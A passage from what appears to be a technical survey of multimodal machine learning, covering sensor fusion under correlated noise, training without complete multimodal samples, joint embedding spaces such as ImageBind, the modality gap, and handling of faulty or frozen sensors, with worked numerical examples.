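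Independence cannot hold exactly here, since a distant pedestrian looks small to both cameras. Chen and colleagues also added the feature-fusion network as a third detector, and the miss rate fell further, to 7.66%, although this network uses the same images as the other two. But the miss rate depends on how the detectors rank their candidates, so a low miss rate does not mean that nine in ten candidates with a score of 0.90 are people.

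### Noise that two sensors share

An agent that slows down when it is unsure needs accurate probabilities, which become less accurate when sensors share noise. If the errors of the two noisy readings are correlated, for instance because both sensors hang from the same vibrating arm, the product rule ignores the correlation. It still uses weights of 0.4 and gives an estimated error of 0.20.

| Correlation of the noise | Reported error | Actual error | Best possible error |
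|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the second reading is a copy of the first, but the rule counts it as new evidence. The estimate is only slightly worse than it could be, but the reported error is little more than half the actual error. The same happens with yes-or-no answers. Multiplying two copies of a 0.8 prediction and renormalizing gives 0.94, and three copies give 0.98, though the right answer is still 0.8.

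Neither laboratory can discover the correlation from its own data, because each has only one of the sensors. A short recording with both would be enough, even without labels, because the covariance of the two readings is 1 if their noise is independent and 1.3 if the noise has a correlation of 0.6.

### The exclusive-or of two bits

Some staircases have a light switch at each end. Depending on the wiring, the lamp is on either when the two switches are in different positions (the exclusive-or of two bits) or when they are in the same position. Suppose people flip both switches at random. One observer records the lower switch and the lamp, and another records the upper switch and the lamp. Each finds that the lamp is on half the time, whatever the position of the switch they recorded.

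Their records would look the same under the opposite wiring, so any learning method that gets only these records must produce the same predictor in both cases. If that predictor is right in a fraction p of situations under one wiring, it is right in 1 − p under the other, so its accuracy averages 50% across the two. More records of the same kind would not help. Neither would recordings of both switches without the lamp, which show only that people flip the switches independently. A single observation of both switches and the lamp together would be enough to identify the wiring.

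The product rule fails here because it wrongly assumes that the switch positions are independent given the lamp's state. Once we know that the lamp is on, the position of one switch reveals the position of the other. But we cannot tell from the separate records that the assumption is wrong.

Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, treat the general case. They consider all the joint distributions that fit a given collection of partial datasets, and note that synergy is impossible to compute without the full distribution. They do derive upper and lower bounds on it from separate labelled datasets and unlabelled pairs. (For the exclusive-or, they put the lower bound at 1 bit, but a lamp that goes on and off at random produces the same partial records with no synergy at all.)

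On real data the bounds can be very wide. For MOSEI, a set of about 23,000 videos with sentiment labels, they ran from 0.01 to 0.97 bits, while the value from complete data was 0.03 bits. For MUStARD, a set of 690 videos with sarcasm labels, they ran from 0.11 to 0.79 bits, and the value from complete data was 0.44 bits. Sarcasm often lies in a contradiction between words and tone, so a system that learned about words and tone from different videos will find it harder to detect than ordinary sentiment.

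### Generative models built from experts

Researchers worked on combining arbitrary sets of inputs well before anyone tested combinations absent from training. Much of this work uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over hidden variables z, and a decoder reconstructs the input from z. The multimodal version has one z for all modalities and assumes that the modalities are independent given z. This is a weaker assumption than independence given the label, because z can also hold anything else the sensors share, such as noise.

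The difficulty is to get a distribution over z from whichever inputs are present. Separate encoders for every set of inputs soon become too numerous, as *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019) points out. Three well-known designs need only M encoders, called experts, and differ in how they combine them:

- MVAE, which Wu and Goodman introduced in 2018, multiplies the experts' distributions and a prior, $p(z)\prod_m q(z \mid x_m)$. An absent input simply drops out of the product.
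- MMVAE, from Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models*, averages the distributions, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m q(z \mid x_m)$.
- MoPoE forms a product for every subset of the inputs and averages the products.

*Aggregation of Dependent Expert Distributions in Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Mancisidor, Jenssen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the differences are easy to calculate. Two experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 8. One gives an estimate of 4 with a variance of 3, the other gives 8 with a variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. With a flat prior, the combined distributions are as follows.

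| Rule | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Product (MVAE) | 7.0 | 0.75 |
| Mixture (MMVAE) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mixture of products (MoPoE) | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Product corrected for correlation | 8.1 | 1.0 |

The ordinary product is overconfident, for the same reason as in the two-sensor calculation. Adding a second sensor cannot make the mixture more certain than the better sensor alone. The last row shows Mancisidor and colleagues' proposed method. It gives the less certain expert a weight close to zero, because with errors this strongly correlated, that expert adds almost no information. The example favors this method because the true value exactly equals the better expert's estimate.

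Kutuzova, Krause and colleagues (2021) compared products of experts with mixtures of experts in *Multimodal Variational Autoencoders for Semi-Supervised Learning* and found that products suit cases where the modalities must all hold at once.

These models don't escape the exclusive-or problem, because learning what the sensors share takes samples that contain them together. *Mixture-of-experts VAEs can disregard variation in surjective multimodal data* (2022) describes MVAE's usual training objective for two inputs, which has one term for the pair and one for each input alone. *Disentangling shared and private latent factors in multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes that a product of normal distributions does not determine its factors, since precisions of 2 and 2 add up to the same total as 3 and 1. An expert trained only inside the product could therefore be badly wrong on its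 own, which is why the objective includes the single-input terms. But the term for the pair needs complete samples. So does the corrected product, because Mancisidor and colleagues choose the correlation by trying five values between 0 and 0.8 and keeping the one that works best.

### Adding features in a common space

Zhang and colleagues built their method for training data with no complete samples at all. It combines features rather than finished predictions, in six steps:

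1. A pretrained encoder for each modality turns the input into tokens, which are short lists of features. A picture token covers a patch of the video over a short time, and a sound token covers a range of time and frequency, so their number and length differ between modalities.
2. A projection module converts these tokens into a common format. Several transformer layers compute weights for mixing them into a fixed number of new tokens, 512 for video and 16 for the robot data, and a linear layer gives each new token 256 numbers.
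3. The model adds up the tokens in matching positions over all available inputs. The sum has the same format for one input as for four, so no input needs a placeholder.
4. An alignment loss pulls the average token of each modality towards a learned reference point. In classification there is one such point per class, and in other tasks the model uses the nearest of 128. Because the loss acts only on the average, single tokens can keep details that are specific to their modality.
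5. Each single-modality encoder supplies pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions averaged over the last 10 or 20 rounds of training.
6. The summed tokens split into two halves, which pass through the same transformer without attending to each other. One half learns from the true labels and the other from the pseudo-labels. In use, the model averages their predictions.

The pseudo-labels are useful when an input lacks the information needed to determine the full label. In a clip labelled "wash carrot", the sound of water suggests washing or rinsing, but it doesn't identify a carrot. A model trained to predict "wash carrot" from sound alone may learn to associate the kitchen's background noise with carrots. A pseudo-label instead spreads probability over the activities that could fit the sound.

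The complete training loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{align}} + L_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha L_{\text{pseudo}},$$

with λ = 0.001 throughout, and α = 3000 for video classification and 1 for the other tasks.

Adding features is closely related to the product rule. If the classifier after the sum were linear, adding features would add the scores for each class, and adding scores multiplies probabilities. The actual classifier is a transformer, which can depart from this rule, but there are no joint samples from which it could learn when to do so.

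### Results on three reorganized datasets

Since no benchmark existed, Zhang and colleagues rearranged three datasets. EPIC-Kitchens-100 has 75,820 clips from head-mounted cameras, with colour pictures, optical flow and sound. They split the training clips into two halves from different kitchens, kept a different modality in each half, and tested on clips with both. The second dataset records a robot handling objects, and the task is to predict the future position of its gripper. One half of the training data kept colour images and depth, the other kept proprioception and force, and the test used all four. The third task is to match YouTube videos with text descriptions. Both parts of the training data kept the colour video, but one also had sound, speech and on-screen text, while the other had features for objects, scenes and faces.

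The video results, as percentages of correctly classified clips, show the contribution of each component:

| Method | Colour and sound | Colour and flow | Sound and flow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion (average of predictions) | 20.2 | 20.7 | 13.2 | 18.0 |
| Plain transformer | 19.3 | 20.1 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| With projection and summation | 23.4 | 24.0 | 16.6 | 21.3 |
| With two branches added | 25.7 | 26.2 | 19.3 | 23.7 |

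The plain transformer is the more powerful design, yet it did worse than averaging in every column. In training, it received tokens from one modality and learned placeholders for the other. Its picture tokens therefore never attended to real sound tokens, so the training loss didn't determine how much weight to give them. In use, real sound tokens replace the placeholders, and because attention weights add up to one, any weight on the sound tokens reduces the weight on the picture tokens. Averaging avoids this problem because each encoder runs under the same conditions as in training.

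A model trained on all the clips with all their modalities reached 26.1%. The full method closed 70% of the gap between averaging and this complete training (5.7 of 8.1 points). Complete training also uses twice as many clips per modality, so part of the remaining 2.4 points may come from the extra clips rather than from training on the modalities together.

On the robot data, the average error fell from 1.29 with late fusion to 1.07. The best of five existing methods that Zhang and colleagues adapted reached 1.22. This test used recordings rather than closed-loop control. In video retrieval, the average rank of the right match improved from 72.3 to 66.2.

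It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better combination. Without the alignment loss and the pseudo-labels, the video model scored 20.2%. Alignment raised this to 21.4% and the pseudo-labels to 23.7%. The pseudo-labels reduce overfitting to weak single inputs, so they might have helped late fusion too, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that. They also tested late fusion only with a plain average, not with the product rule. In the pedestrian test, switching from averaging to the product cut misses by more than half. A plain average is probably an especially weak baseline on the robot data, where it weights images as heavily as the robot's own joint sensors in estimating the gripper's position.

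The validation sets also contain complete, labelled samples, including 6,750 for video. Developers who use these samples to choose settings have some information about the supposedly unseen combination.

### Later tests with held-out combinations

Later work often links inputs that were never seen together through a third input that was paired with each of them in training. *Continual Cross-Modal Generalization* (2025) trains in three stages, on video with text, then sound with text, then images with text, and tests pairs that never occurred together in training, such as video and sound. Its method raised the scores of four existing models on video-and-sound tasks by an average of just over 3% after the second stage and about 2% after the third.

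*Contrastive Mixed Prompt Learning for Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests sentiment recognition from text, voice and face. In each of six experiments, the training data contain only four or five of the seven possible combinations of these inputs, never all three at once, and the test data contain all seven. The method gives a language model a learned prompt for each combination. Prompts for unseen combinations have no training samples, so a router blends all seven prompts according to the input, and additional losses tie related prompts together. For example, the prompts for text with voice and text with face constrain the one for voice with face.

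Averaged over the six experiments, Xu and colleagues' method was more accurate than LNLN, a recent method for missing inputs, by 8.3, 6.5 and 1.7 points on three datasets. These gains are weak evidence of success on unseen combinations. The scores pool seen and unseen combinations, so the whole advantage could come from the seen ones. And when Xu and colleagues removed the losses that tie the prompts together, accuracy in one experiment fell by only 0.9 points on the first dataset, from 76.88 to 75.96, still above the best rival's 69.77. Most of the lead therefore comes from other parts of the system, possibly the language model itself.

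The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation*, Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline two kinds of brain damage in MRI scans, treating four types of scan (T1w, T2w, FLAIR and DWI) as separate modalities. In one experiment, each of the 103 training patients had a T1w scan and just one of the other three. The researchers then used 62 other patients to test the eight combinations that never occurred in training.

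They compared three networks. A U-Net receives all scans as channels of one image, with zeros for absent ones. U-HeMIS encodes each scan separately and passes on the mean and variance of the features. Their own network, MMAR, computes a weight for each scan at each location. MMAR scored highest on six of the eight unseen combinations. Its Dice score (the overlap with an expert's outline, where 100 is a perfect match) averaged 50.4 over all eight, 3.3 points lower than the 53.7 it reached after training on complete data. The other two networks lost 3.9 and 5.0 points.

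These averages don't show whether the additional scan helps at all, which matters most to a user. FLAIR is the most informative single scan, and the table shows what happened when the networks also received T2w.

| Network | Trained on complete data: FLAIR → FLAIR and T2w | Never trained on the pair: FLAIR → FLAIR and T2w |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 50.99 → 55.02 | 50.98 → 48.30 |
| U-HeMIS | 50.02 → 56.67 | 50.97 → 47.86 |
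| MMAR | 51.38 → 56.56 | 48.88 → 49.46 |

After complete training, adding the T2w scan to FLAIR raised every score by at least four points. When the two scans had never occurred together in training, adding T2w lowered the scores of two networks and raised the third by only 0.6. These networks had also trained on a third as many T2w scans, and they scored 1.6 to 3.5 points lower on T2w alone. But a weaker second scan should not have pushed two of them below their scores on FLAIR alone, which they could have matched by ignoring T2w.

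Even these scores depend on some complete data. For each combination of scans, Phitidis and colleagues saved the version of each network that did best on 41 validation patients with all four scans. A hospital with that many complete, labelled cases could use them to check whether adding T2w helps. Without any, it could not tell that the second scan was making the outlines worse.

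## Accepting a type of sensor that was absent from training

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot adds a thermal camera so that the arm can tell a hot pan from a cold one. The task model was not trained on thermal images, so it needs an encoder for the camera and a link between the new features and the ones it already uses. An encoder can learn a good deal from thermal images alone, but they are not enough to establish the link.

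### A third sensor with an unknown sign

In the two-sensor calculation, both readings equal the signal s plus noise with a variance of 0.5, and the best estimate has an error of 0.20. A third sensor with the same amount of noise gives the reading $x_3 = g s + e_3$, where g is either +1 or −1, but it is not known whether the reading rises or falls as the gripper moves away from the cup. If s is normally distributed, the third sensor's data alone does not determine g, because the readings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.5 in either case.

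An engineer who guesses the sign correctly can give all three readings a weight of 2/7, which lowers the error to 0.14. If the guess is wrong, the same weights raise the error to 0.63. The average of the two errors is 0.39, so without further information it is better to leave the new sensor disconnected.

A data sheet that states the sign would be enough. Encoders can likewise take a sensor's physical properties as an extra input. This approach suits satellite cameras because each one records light in bands of known wavelengths. An encoder that has learned from many bands how pictures change with wavelength may cope with a new band that lies between two familiar ones. Touch sensors don't measure light, so the encoder could not use their properties to relate them to the cameras in this way.

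Paired readings also provide a link. If we multiply simultaneous readings from the first and third sensors and add up the products, the sign of the sum matches g about 95% of the time with five pairs and 99% with ten. A robot that keeps its old sensors can collect these pairs by running with the new one switched on, and nobody has to measure the true distance.

Paired readings can only link what the sensors have in common. If a pan looks the same hot or cold, nothing in the colour picture corresponds to its heat. To learn what heat means for the task, the robot needs examples in which heat matters.

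### Joint embedding spaces

Researchers have built this kind of link on a large scale with joint embedding spaces, in which inputs with the same meaning should lie close together whatever their modality. CLIP learned such a space from pictures and their captions. One encoder turns picture i into a list of numbers $q_i$, another turns its caption into $k_i$, and the model scales both to length 1. The contrastive loss for the picture is

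$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(q_i^{\top} k_j/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all the captions in the current batch. The product $q_i^{\top} k_j$ is the cosine similarity of a picture and a caption, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences count. If a picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the only other one, the model gives the right caption a probability of 0.81 at τ = 0.07, but only 0.52 at τ = 1.

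Six modalities can form 15 pairs, and many of them have no large dataset. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) used only the five pairs that include images. It kept image and text encoders that had already been trained on billions of captioned pictures, left them unchanged, and trained encoders for sound, depth, thermal pictures and motion sensors to match the embeddings of the accompanying images. Sound and text were never paired in training, but their embeddings ended up near those of the same images. The system can therefore classify a sound by comparing its embedding with those of written descriptions of the classes and picking the closest.

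The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The specialists are the best published systems that trained on labelled data for the test.

| Test | Guessing | ImageBind | Specialist | Source of the image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: 50 classes (ESC) | 2.75 | 66.9 | 97.0 | AudioSet |
| Depth: 10 kinds of scene (NYU-D) | 10.0 | 54.0 | 76.7 | SUN RGB-D |
| Depth: 19 kinds of scene (SUN-D) | 5.26 | 35.1 | 64.9 | SUN RGB-D |
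| Thermal: 2 classes (LLVIP) | 50.0 | 63.4 | not given | LLVIP |
| Motion: 108 scenarios (Ego4D) | 0.9 | 25.0 | not given | Ego4D |

Girdhar and colleagues call this ability "emergent zero-shot" classification, meaning that the system trained on examples of the new modality paired with images but none paired with text. In the last three rows, the image pairs came from the same dataset as the test. The sound result is the most convincing, since its test used a different dataset from its training pairs and its score is close to the 68.6% of AudioCLIP, a model trained on sound with text.

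The depth results are largely due to the similarity between depth maps and photographs. When Girdhar and colleagues fed depth maps to the ordinary image encoder as greyscale images, it scored 41.9% on NYU-D and 25.4% on SUN-D without training on depth. The result for thermal images, which matters most for the kitchen robot, is only 13 points above chance.

The scores also depend on how closely the paired data match and on the size of the image encoder. In smaller experiments, the SUN-D score was 26.7% when each depth map showed exactly the same part of the scene as its colour image, and 16.0% when the two showed different parts. A larger image encoder raised the depth score by 7 points and the sound score by 4, although the depth and sound encoders stayed the same size.

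Some models use a bridge other than images. LanguageBind links video, infrared, depth and sound through text, as *Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes, while UniBind uses central points derived from descriptions enriched by a language model. The choice of bridge affects which information an encoder keeps, because the loss rewards only information that helps identify the right match. A thermal encoder trained to match colour pictures could discard a pan's heat if the pan looks the same hot or cold. Training it to match captions that mention the heat would encourage it to keep that information.

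Better use of data can greatly reduce the computation needed to build these spaces, but they still depend on many matched examples. *EBind* (Broadbent, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for images, text, video, sound and 3D shapes on a single GPU in a few hours, and reports that it outperformed models 4 to 17 times its size. The training data included 6.7 million automatically assembled sets of all five modalities, a million human-rated triples and 3.4 million captioned items.

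### The modality gap

Matching inputs may still lie far apart in a joint space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that pictures and texts occupy separate regions in models such as CLIP, and called the distance between these regions the modality gap. This differs from the missing-modality gap, which is a difference between two scores. In their account, the outputs of a freshly initialized network all lie in a narrow cone, and two encoders start with different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature.

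A short calculation shows why the loss allows this. Take a space with no gap and give every embedding one more coordinate, c for pictures and −c for texts. Shrink the other coordinates by a factor of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ to keep the length at 1. A picture and a text that had a similarity of u now have

$$u' = (1-c^2)\,u - c^2.$$

Subtracting the same constant from every similarity doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels out of the fraction. Multiplying the temperature by $1-c^2$ offsets the shrinkage, so the loss stays the same.

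With c = 0.6, a picture and a perfectly matching caption have a similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Two pictures that had a similarity of 0 now have 0.36, because they have the same value in the extra coordinate. So each picture is closer to an unrelated picture than to its own caption.

The calculation explains why a gap can persist through training, but not how it arises. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports an idealized experiment without the separate cones or the other suspected causes. A gap still remained after training, so the paper attributes it to the contrastive loss. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other researchers' further explanations, including mismatched pairs, too little training and biased information in the data. It also cites two earlier studies in which narrowing the gap after training sometimes made the model worse at its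 tasks. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), CLIP-style models often still have a pronounced gap.

Whether the gap does harm depends on how a system uses the space. When ImageBind compares one sound with 50 written descriptions, all the candidates are texts, so a constant offset does not change their ranking. A classifier trained on picture embeddings and then applied to sound embeddings is more likely to be harmed. In the example, the extra coordinate is always 0.6 in training and −0.6 in use. For a linear classifier, this shifts each class's score by an amount that does not depend on the sound. If the shift favours one class strongly enough, the classifier will choose it every time.

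### Classifying a modality held out of training

Liu and colleagues used their ModalBed benchmark to test classifiers on a modality absent from their training. A small network learns to classify the embeddings of two modalities and then has to classify those of a third. In the weak form of modality generalization, all the embeddings come from one joint space. In the strong form, the third modality's encoder has trained on that modality alone.

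The benchmark uses three datasets: MSR-VTT (video, sound and text, 20 classes), NYUDv2 (colour images, depth and text, 23 classes) and VGGSound-S (video, sound and text, 310 classes). It holds out each modality in turn. The encoders for the joint space come from ImageBind, LanguageBind or UniBind and stay frozen. Liu and colleagues compared 13 algorithms, three from multimodal learning and ten from domain generalization, a field that develops methods for data from sources not seen in training.

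The next table shows the scores for ImageBind's encoders and the simplest of the ten algorithms, which minimizes the average error over the training modalities. Its settings were the ones that worked best on held-back samples of the training modalities, so choosing them required no labelled data from the new sensor. "Recurring score" is a value that many of the algorithms reached on the same test, with little or no variation between runs.

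| Held-out modality | Uniform guessing | Recurring score | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT: video | 5.0 | 11.1 | 51.2 | 11.1 |
| MSR-VTT: sound | 5.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 11.8 |
| MSR-VTT: text | 5.0 | 11.0 | 39.0 | 10.8 |
| NYUDv2: depth | 4.3 | 22.3 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| NYUDv2: colour images | 4.3 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 16.6 |
| NYUDv2: text | 4.3 | 22.4 | 74.1 | 22.4 |
| VGGSound-S: video | 0.3 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
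| VGGSound-S: sound | 0.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| VGGSound-S: text | 0.3 | 2.3 | 27.0 | 2.3 |

Liu and colleagues note that all the methods did better than random in the strong setting, and take this as a sign that they capture something the modalities share. But uniform guessing is too low a baseline. Different algorithms repeatedly scored 11.1% or 22.3%, which is unlikely if they were responding to the inputs. They most likely gave the same answer, a common class, for every test item. Methods in the strong setting barely improved on these recurring scores. With settings chosen on the training modalities, no algorithm scored above 11.8% on MSR-VTT, 24.3% on NYUDv2 or 2.9% on VGGSound-S.

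We would expect this failure from the example with the unknown sign. The isolated encoder learns by masking 30% of each sample in two different ways and pulling the embeddings of the two versions together. Its loss depends only on similarities within the new modality, so rotating all of its embeddings together would not change the loss. Training therefore doesn't determine which rotation a classifier trained on other modalities will receive. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that large encoders trained separately become more alike, but two sets of embeddings can have the same arrangement and still be rotated relative to each other.

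Weak generalization clearly works on MSR-VTT and VGGSound-S. On NYUDv2, the high score for text is little evidence of generalization, because the dataset's text descriptions were made from the class names. Generalization to depth failed, with none of the 13 algorithms scoring above 23.7%, regardless of the encoders or how Liu and colleagues chose the settings.

ImageBind's depth encoder reached 54.0% on a ten-class scene test by comparing depth maps with text. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the modality gap may partly explain the difference in results. The gap cancels out when all the candidates are texts, but not when a classifier moves from one modality to another.

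A joint space that is better by other measures isn't necessarily better for accepting a type of sensor that was absent from training. Liu and colleagues describe LanguageBind as superior at linking modalities, but the simplest algorithm classified 16.7% of the MSR-VTT sounds correctly with its encoders, half as many as with ImageBind's.

### Learning the link from unlabelled recordings

A developer without a ready-made joint space can record the old and new sensors together and learn the link from those recordings. *MMG-Ego4D* (Gong, Mohan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on activities filmed with head-mounted cameras that also recorded sound and motion, with 167 hours of unlabelled recordings and 35 hours of labelled ones.

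The model first learned from the unlabelled recordings to give similar representations to video, sound and motion from the same moment, by matching sound and motion each to the video. Gong and colleagues then trained it to recognize 65 activities from labelled data in some modalities and tested it on the others. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on labelled data from the same sensor used in the test.

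| Sensor in the test | Labels from the same sensor | Labels from another sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 52.4 | 31.0 (from sound), 20.0 (from motion) |
| Sound | 39.5 | 43.4 (from video) |
| Motion | 29.8 | 35.7 (from video) |

For sound and motion, labelled video was more useful than labelled data from the sensor itself. This resembles the advantage that Lu's theorem allows. The comparison isn't entirely even, because only the cross-sensor model trained on the 167 unlabelled hours. In the other direction, the transfer cost more than 20 points. (The paper's text describes this direction as the more successful one, but its table shows the opposite.)

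The first stage, alignment, is essential. With labels from sound and motion, the model classified 25.0% of the videos correctly. Without alignment, it scored 2.4%, barely above the 1.5% expected from guessing among 65 activities. Gong and colleagues call the task "zero-shot cross-modal generalization" and describe the training and test modalities as disjoint, which is true only of the labelled data. The model had already learned from many hours of all three sensors running together.

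In their few-shot test, the model had even more prior contact with video, because it had already trained on the 65 other activities with labels and all three sensors. It then got five examples of each of five new activities in sound and motion, and classified videos of the same activities. It was right 50.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

### Adding touch and sound to a robot policy

A robot policy has to learn how to act on a new sensor's readings, as well as how to recognize objects from them. In *Beyond Sight*, Jones, Mees and colleagues (2025) started with Octo, a robot policy trained on a large collection of camera recordings. They mounted two touch sensors, a microphone and a motion sensor on a robot arm and recorded 26,866 remote-controlled demonstrations. All of them include touch data, and those for pressing buttons also include sound.

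Simply continuing the training on this data did not work well. The policy kept relying on its cameras and ignored the new sensors, much as a network with one fast-learning input neglects the others. Jones and colleagues therefore used language as a bridge and added two losses to the usual one for imitating the demonstrated movements:

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + L_{\text{contrast}} + L_{\text{language}}.$$

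The contrastive term pulls the combined sensor features towards a matching instruction, such as one that mentions a squishy red object. The language term trains the model to produce that instruction from the sensor data, for every combination of sensors. In the hardest task, picking an object out of a paper bag, the policy did best with both terms. Leaving out either one reduced performance most on unfamiliar objects.

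Touch was useful in the bag task, where the bag blocks the scene camera's view and leaves the wrist camera in poor light. A version of Octo fine-tuned with cameras alone did considerably worse than the full policy on this task, but it was competitive at picking objects from an open tray and pressing buttons.

Further tests varied the instruction while all the sensors stayed on. When two objects in the bag matched the same visual description, adding a description of how the right one felt raised the rate of reaching it from 30% to 55%, but the rate of successful grasps rose only from 25% to 30%. The policy can therefore use words about touch. Measuring how much it relies on the touch sensors themselves would require switching them off during the task.

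The robot also used language to pass information from one step to the next. It pressed an unfamiliar button, described the sound, and used that description as an instruction to find a familiar button with the same sound.

Jones and colleagues describe several of these abilities as zero-shot, but they mean that the instructions and objects were new, not the sensors. The policy was trained on thousands of demonstrations that included touch. Its touch encoder had earlier been trained on touch data paired with pictures and text, so touch was already partly linked to language before the robot's first recording.

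## Sensors that still report but report wrongly

Any sensor a robot learns to use can also mislead it. If the kitchen robot's touch sensor wears out, it may keep sending readings, and a policy trained with touch will act on them. The availability flag stays at 1, so the model gives the readings the same weight as when the sensor worked.

Noise adds random errors to a sensor's readings, and drift slowly shifts all of them in one direction. A delayed sensor delivers correct readings too late, while a frozen one repeats its last reading. In falsification, someone deliberately supplies a false reading. In wearable devices, such faults can affect one data stream or several at once (Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues, 2026, *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series*).

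### An old reading in place of a current one

In the two-sensor calculation, both readings have a weight of 0.4 and the error is 0.20. Suppose the second sensor freezes and keeps delivering a reading from long ago. The old reading is plausible, with the usual variance of 1.5, but it is unrelated to the present signal. The error becomes

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 \times 0.5 + 0.4^2 \times 1.5 = 0.36 + 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.68.$$

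Replacing the second reading with a zero gives an error of 0.44. Acting on the old value instead adds 0.24 to that error.

The same weights give these errors for other faults:

| State of the second sensor | Error | Worse than a zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.20 | never |
| Extra noise with variance v | 0.20 + 0.16v | v exceeds 1.5 |
| Every reading shifted by b, through drift or falsification | 0.20 + 0.16b² | b exceeds 1.22 |
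| Delayed, with a correlation of ρ between the old signal and the present one | 0.68 − 0.48ρ | ρ is below 0.5 |
| Frozen long ago | 0.68 | always, on average |

A slightly faulty sensor is therefore still worth having. A frozen sensor does little harm at first because its last reading is almost current, but the error rises from 0.20 towards 0.68 as the scene changes. This fits Suh and colleagues' finding that simulated robots did worse with frozen images than with black ones.

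### Signs of a fault

A monitor can compare a sensor's current readings with those from when the sensor worked properly. Mohapatra and colleagues' detector measures how badly a model of clean data reconstructs the sensor's stream, and how far the stream's frequency spectrum is from that of clean data. Such tests suit faults that make the data look unusual, such as static in a recording.

A frozen sensor repeats a value that looks normal. The fault is detectable only because the value never changes, whereas noise makes a working sensor's readings vary. Checking for this variation does not catch a delayed sensor, because its readings still vary normally.

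Comparing a sensor with another one can reveal delay. When both sensors in the example are healthy, the difference between their readings has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the second reading is old and unrelated to the first, the variance is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Assuming normal distributions, an alarm that goes off when the difference exceeds 1.96 in either direction gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy cases but catches only 26% of the old readings. Adding up the squared differences over ten independent moments raises the detection rate to 81% at the same false alarm rate, but a robot may have acted on ten bad readings by then.

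The comparison also requires sensors that measure related things. An accelerometer and a skin-temperature sensor "disagree by design", as Mohapatra and colleagues put it, so a large difference between them may just mean that each provides information the other doesn't.

### Which of two sensors is wrong?

An alarm does not identify the faulty sensor. The two readings are independent, each with a variance of 1.5, whether the first or the second is old, so no test on them can distinguish the two cases.

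Outside information about which sensor is at fault can reduce the error. Suppose exactly one of the two readings is old. If nothing indicates which, the best linear estimate gives each a weight of 1/3 and has an error of 0.67. If records show that the second sensor is four times as likely to be at fault, the best weights are 0.53 for the first and 0.13 for the second, and the error falls to 0.55. Knowing for certain which reading is old would reduce it to 0.33.

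A third sensor allows a majority vote, which works if only one of the three is wrong. But suppose the second and third sensors send their data through the same computer, and it falls behind. Both then deliver readings from the same past moment. These readings agree as closely as those from two healthy sensors would, but differ from the first sensor's, so the vote discards the only sensor that is reporting correctly.

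If the software then gives the two remaining readings their usual weights of 0.4 each, the error is 1.80. Skipping the vote and weighting all three readings by 2/7 each would have given an error of 0.96, and always answering 0 would have given 1. So a vote among sensors with a shared weakness can be much worse than no vote. Fog, a power supply, a clock or a software update can all create such a weakness.

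### Turning down a doubtful input

If the noise level of each sensor is known, the best weights follow directly. For a signal with variance 1 and independent noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$ in sensor i,

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1 + \sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Suppose the noise variance of the second sensor rises from 0.5 to 2. The old weights give an error of 0.44, and dropping the sensor gives 0.33. Reducing its weight to 0.14 and raising the first sensor's to 0.57 gives 0.29, so the noisy sensor is still worth keeping. An old, unrelated reading, however, should get a weight of zero.

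Reliability gating tries to weight each sensor by its reliability, which it estimates anew for every input. A gate trained only on healthy sensors has no examples of faults to learn from, so designers either add faults to the training data or attach a separate detector.

Mohapatra and colleagues combine a detector with a measure of how strongly the model relies on each sensor, which they derive from the size of the gradients during training. For each sample, they compute

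$$\beta = \frac{\text{reliance on the sensors without an alarm}}{\text{reliance on all sensors}}.$$

If β reaches a set threshold, the system drops every suspect stream. Otherwise it keeps them and multiplies their features by factors between 0 and 1. In a hypothetical case with a threshold of 60%, the system would drop a suspect temperature sensor that accounts for 10% of its reliance, because the other sensors account for 90%. It would keep a suspect accelerometer that accounts for 50% and scale down its features.

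They tested this on four datasets from wearable sensors, with artificial faults and three models. Dropping every suspect stream did serious damage. On PAMAP2, a dataset of physical activities, it lowered one model's macro F1 from 0.92 to 0.68, while the selective method kept it at 0.92. (Some of these tests corrupt all the sensors, which makes dropping them look especially bad.)

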